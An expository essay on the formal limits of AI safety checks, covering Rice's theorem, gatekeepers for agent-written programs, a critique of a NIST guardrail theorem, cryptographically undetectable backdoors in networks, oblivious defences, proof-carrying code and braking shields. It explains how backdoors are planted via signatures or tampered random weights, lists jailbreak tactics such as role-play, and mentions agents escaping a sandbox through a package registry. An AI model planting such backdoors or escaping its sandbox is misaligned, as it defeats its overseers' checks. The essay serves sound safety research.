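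The preprint also argues that safe policies have measure zero among all possible policies, so a policy picked at random would be safe with probability zero. Engineers don't pick designs at random, so this result doesn't rule out building a safe one. Similarly, a number picked at random between 0 and 10 is whole with probability zero, but people can choose a whole number deliberately.

There is a real theorem behind many such claims, though, and its exact wording determines what it forbids.

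### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When we give D its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong. Therefore H can't exist. This result is known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

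In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result on the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns *behavioural* properties, which depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not on its code. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide any non-trivial behavioural property for all programs.

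The proof turns questions about halting into questions about the property. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose E lacks the property. (If E has it, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program Q has it. Now take any program M and any input w, and write a program R that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then runs Q on R's own input. If M stops on w, R gives the same outputs as Q, so R has the property. If M never stops, R never reaches Q and behaves like E, so R lacks it. A general method for deciding whether programs have the property would therefore also decide whether any M stops on any w, and Turing proved that no general method can do that.

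Strictly, this covers only a program's outputs, whereas "never deletes a file" is about what the program does while it runs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use the same construction for such properties. The new program runs M and then takes the forbidden action, so it is safe exactly when M never stops.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, as Leroy did for CompCert and Klein did for seL4. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant, as in Hoare's rule for loops. Some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given formal theory, but engineers can avoid them by designing a system so that a proof exists, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

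### Fixed networks and open-ended agents

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a trained network that runs once on an input of limited size, because the network stops after a fixed number of operations and has finitely many possible inputs. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. In principle, trying them all would settle any precise question about the model's outputs. That would take far too long, and the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks suggests that no shortcut will always be fast. But the obstacle is computing time, and verifiers do succeed on particular networks.

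The difficulty returns when a language model works as an agent. An agent that can write notes to a file, read them back and run programs can carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can. A user could tell it to check one whole number after another until Pólya's conjecture fails, and then to delete the backups. Each call to the network is a finite calculation, but whether the backups survive depends on a question in number theory. In this case we know the agent would delete them when it reached 906,150,257, the first number for which the conjecture fails.

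Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Nobody yet knows whether the program will ever open the safe. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have no proof.

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem doesn't arise for them. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for that many steps without outside input and hasn't done the forbidden thing, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever and never do it. But even a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, too many to check this way. An agent may also use other people's servers as tools, and then a description of its own computer doesn't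 cover everything its behaviour depends on.

### Rulebooks for programs that agents write

Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each program may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. He asks whether the two rulebooks could cover all programs exactly.

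We can confirm that a program breaks the rule "never open the safe" by running it until it opens the safe. But no procedure can confirm all the programs that obey the rule and no others, since that would solve the halting problem. For the rule "eventually answer every request", no procedure can confirm exactly the programs that obey it, or exactly those that break it. A program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next one, and a program that hasn't answered yet may only be slow. Both limits also apply to the rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it has read.

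For any sound rulebook, we can write a safe program that the rulebook can't be used to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the program would find it and open the safe, and a sound rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker.

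If programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can always get an answer by running each one for T steps. It can't always get one much sooner by reading the code, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Any gatekeeper that answers well before the limit is wrong about the program written this way against it. A check that is always much faster than running the program must therefore sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer.

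Pérez-Acle also measured how often such trouble occurs by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, about 1.6 per cent opened the safe. Watching each program for eight steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones of a given length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. The hard cases are thus mostly programs that somebody has built to be hard, so these results give little reassurance where attackers write the programs.

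Kang and Kim apply similar reasoning to testing. Logicians call "this program is safe" a Π₁ statement, a claim about every input and every number of steps, so one failure refutes it but no list of successes confirms it. By contrast, "this sentence has a proof" is a Σ₁ statement, which a single example confirms. Kang and Kim prove that using a better AI system to suggest attacks doesn't change this. Any search that stops after a number of attempts set by a computable rule will find nothing wrong with infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses its attempts.

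This is correct, but they also define assurance as all-or-nothing and available only from a proof. By that definition, ten million clean trials provide no assurance about the next one. Yet by the rule of three, such trials can support a claim of a very low failure rate if later cases come from the same distribution. Their definition is better suited to defending against attackers than to preventing accidents.

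Both papers are preprints that have not been through a journal's peer review, but their claims are carefully limited. Pérez-Acle writes that he doesn't claim that agents in use will fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless.

### The NIST theorem about guardrails

The 2026 result that attracted the boldest headlines came from Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It concerns *guardrails*, the filters and rules that are supposed to stop an AI system from responding to unacceptable prompts. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May. NIST announced in a news release that some prompt will get an AI system to ignore its rules, whatever they are. Help Net Security ran the same claim as a headline, "Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt."

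The proof in Vassilev's 2025 preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It first shows that a policy blocks infinitely many prompts if prompts can have any length. It also assumes a checker that accepts only true statements that come with a proof. For each blocked prompt x, the proof uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits". This statement is true for all but finitely many blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many algorithms of up to n bits and each outputs at most one prompt.

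Suppose the checker could confirm this statement for some prompt. A short program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof, and print it. This program needs some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. When n is large, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that supposedly no program this short can print. So for large n, the checker can't confirm any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

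The theorem's conclusion is about how long a program must be to print a prompt, not whether a guardrail stops the prompt. The prompts in the proof are by definition ones that the policy blocks. For example, a guardrail that refused every prompt would satisfy all the theorem's premises. The checker still couldn't confirm some true statements about the refused prompts, but no prompt would get through. Vassilev's claim that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy" therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

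A second version of the theorem accounts for the limits that real systems place on prompt length, but it has a further problem. If short algorithms can output all the blocked prompts, the statement about x is false. The proof counts this case as a success because the checker doesn't confirm the statement, but proving the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't confirm.

None of this shows that existing guardrails are strong. Vassilev lists many ways to get around them, such as hiding a request in a poem or a role-play, or building up to it gradually over a conversation. He advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and planning for quick recovery. That is sensible, but the reasons for it come from experiments rather than from proof. Peer review is no guide here to how well a paper's public claims match its proof, since the two unreviewed preprints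 stay much closer to what they prove.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, FOCS 2022) proves a result that limits what people can learn about a network by testing it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank tests the network on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it, and it sells this service to applicants.

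The company can build the backdoor using digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the signer has a secret key for signing messages and publishes another key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The company adds a part to the network that checks whether the last digits of the numbers in an application are a valid signature of the rest. If they are, this part overrides the network's answer. Otherwise the network behaves exactly as before.

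To find an input on which the altered network differs from the original, a tester would have to produce a valid signature without the secret key. If one string in 2²⁵⁶ is valid, a tester making a billion random guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about a 4 in 10⁵¹ chance of finding it. Assuming that secure signatures exist, no cleverer but still efficient search can find such an input either.

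This construction doesn't hide the extra part, so someone who reads the network's numbers might notice it. A second construction stays hidden even from someone who reads them. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, where each unit calculates the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs and training adjusts only how the network combines these cosines. The company follows the agreed training procedure but tampers with the random weights, picking them so that adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a wave. That reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of their total, so "reject" becomes "approve".

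Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with all its weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption that should resist quantum computers.

Anyone who sees an application before and after it is altered to trigger the second backdoor can subtract one version from the other and learn the secret vector. The network is also far simpler than a language model, and it is unclear whether the backdoor would survive further training. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later researchers extended the idea to some language models, but only if even the honest models contain deliberately scrambled circuits. The paper's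 own goal is a stronger kind of concealment, in which clean and backdoored networks follow almost the same probability distribution, so more computing power would not help a detector.

These results also limit network verifiers. Suppose a training method always produces networks that resist small changes to their inputs. An attacker could use an undetectable backdoor to produce networks that look the same but can be fooled near every input. A sound verifier never approves the attacker's networks. If it is also efficient, it must reject almost all the robust networks too, because otherwise its results would distinguish the two groups. An efficient verifier therefore can't be both sound and complete here.

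An honest trainer can escape this by supplying evidence beyond the network itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a proof that the training program ran exactly as agreed, with random numbers that the customer provided or checked. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training. The proof also helps only customers who can specify the training procedure, and many hire a company because they can't.

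An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) points out in the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the network has to learn from the labels of those examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the network, so the backdoor doesn't work. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a tester who has no reason to suspect a backdoor may never see any.

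### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can sometimes remove a backdoor they can't detect. The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers on a dial that wraps round to 0 after n − 1, but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, we choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The u's cancel, so the answer is right whenever all three calculations are right, which happens about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If we repeat this about a hundred times with a fresh u each time, the majority answer is wrong only about 1 per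 cent of the time, and we don't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same approach works for a network if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. For example, if the correct answer is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, its value at x is its value at x + r minus its value at r, for any r. The user can work out the answer for a suspicious application from the network's answers to other inputs, chosen at random so that each looks ordinary. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs is unlikely to affect any of these.

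Randomised smoothing doesn't give this protection, because it takes its votes from inputs close to x. An attacker who designs the network can plant wrong answers throughout that neighbourhood.

Goldwasser and colleagues trust the network only as far as its measured accuracy, but they have to assume something about the correct answers. Their methods work for answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some yes-or-no rules, such as those that depend on only a few features. They also show that no such method can work without some assumption about the data. It would take experiments to find out whether loan defaults follow a rule of this kind, and nobody knows such a rule for the correct replies of a language model.

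### Checkers that approve only what comes with a proof

The impossibility theorems rule out a checker that gives the right verdict on every program. They allow one that rejects every program it can't confirm is safe, even if some of those programs are safe. Pérez-Acle says such a checker needs a list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. It can admit or reject the rest. Linux uses this kind of checker for eBPF, which lets users run small programs inside the operating system's kernel. The checker admits only programs it can prove safe.

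A crude list can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried the simplest safe list, which admits only programs with no instruction to open the safe. It admitted 72 per cent of all possible safe machines with three states, but only 47 per cent of those with five.

George Necula's *proof-carrying code*, published in 1997, reduces this loss by making the sender do the hard work. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as "read only memory that belongs to you". The sender supplies a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver uses the program's instructions to calculate a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy, then checks that the proof establishes this formula. It runs the program only if the proof passes this check.

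For example, a program might examine packets of data from a network under a policy that allows it to read only positions 0 to L − 1 of a packet of length L. If the program contains the instruction "if i is at least 0 and less than L, read position i", the formula to prove is that a number between 0 and L − 1 lies between 0 and L − 1, which is easy. Without the test on i, the formula would be that every i lies in that range, which is false, so no sender could supply a proof.

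The receiver doesn't have to trust the sender or know how the sender found the proof. If somebody alters the program on the way, the proof will no longer fit the program's formula, unless the altered program is also safe. The sender can therefore be an AI agent, and AI systems can now write such proofs for large amounts of software. The receiver still has to trust the policy, the checker and the description of the machine, as with any verified program.

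Turing's theorem implies that some safe programs have no safety proof that the receiver would accept. For example, a program that runs a calculation and then reads forbidden memory is safe if the calculation never ends, but the sender may be unable to prove that it never ends, so the receiver rejects the program. This is rarely a great loss, because the sender can usually leave out the forbidden read.

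### A shield for the brakes

A network that drives a car chooses a new action many times a second, so nobody could write a separate proof for each one. Engineers can instead place a short hand-written program, called a *shield*, between the network and the car, and prove one theorem about that program. The shield lets an action through if it can confirm that the action is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. It resembles the backup controller in the Guaranteed Safe AI architecture.

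Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. From speed v, the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The shield's rule is that the clear distance ahead must never fall below v²/10 metres. Ten times a second, the shield takes the acceleration the network proposes, calculates the car's speed and position a tenth of a second later, and checks whether the rule would still hold. If not, the shield brakes as hard as possible.

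| Clear distance at 20 m/s | Network's proposal | Clear distance after 0.1 s | Distance needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | speed up by 2 m/s² | 57.99 m | 40.80 m | allow |
| 41 m | keep the same speed | 39.00 m | 40.00 m | brake instead |

In the second case, braking slows the car to 19.5 metres per second with about 39.03 metres clear. It needs 38.03 metres to stop, so it still has a metre to spare.

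The proof uses the rule as an invariant. If the rule holds at the start and the shield allows an action, the rule still holds a tenth of a second later, because the shield has just checked this. If the shield brakes instead, the car slows from v to a lower speed u and covers (v² − u²)/10 metres. The clear distance and the stopping distance both shrink by exactly that amount, so the rule still holds. By induction it holds at every later moment, and the car can't reach the obstacle.

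The proof doesn't refer to the network, so the theorem holds for any network, including one with an undetectable backdoor. At 20 metres per second, 40 metres must stay clear whatever action the network outputs. However, the shield also rejects some safe actions. For example, it will brake for a parked car that the network would have steered round.

The theorem assumes that the sensors report the right distance. If they report 40 metres when only 35 are clear, the shield will start braking too late, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A network often detects the obstacles, and a backdoor in it could defeat the shield. The theorem also assumes that the brakes respond at once and perform as described. On ice they won't, as in the earlier self-driving car example.

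The guarantee also holds only if the obstacle stands still. A child who steps into the road 20 metres ahead breaks the rule before the shield can act, and the rule doesn't cover a lorry close behind. Engineers can allow for some of this by assuming weaker brakes, a slower response or obstacles that move towards the car, but the shield then rejects more safe actions.

### Why "harmless advice" has no such rule

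The braking rule works because harm here means a collision, which depends on distances and speeds the car can measure, and because the result of each action can be predicted from mechanics. A shield for advice would need a model of how people respond to what they read, which nobody has. The same sentence about the safe dose of a medicine may help one reader and endanger another, depending on facts about them that the shield can't measure.

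The shield also relies on an action, braking, that is always safe when the rule holds. Silence, the natural equivalent for a chatbot, may not always be safe. If a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed tablets, a refusal may do more harm than an imperfect answer.

A second network trained to block harmful replies may help a lot in practice, but no theorem connects its verdicts with harm.

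Precise rules are easier to find for an agent's actions than for its words. A shield can block any payment above £100, any command that deletes a database, or any program that arrives without a proof. The rules also have to cover repeated actions, because an agent limited to £100 at a time could still empty an account through many payments. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring visible actions, such as recording a signed approval before changing any file, because a finite record can show that the program took them.

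Such a shield works only if every action passes through it. Kang and Kim note that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left their sandbox through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but nothing was checking what passed through the registry.
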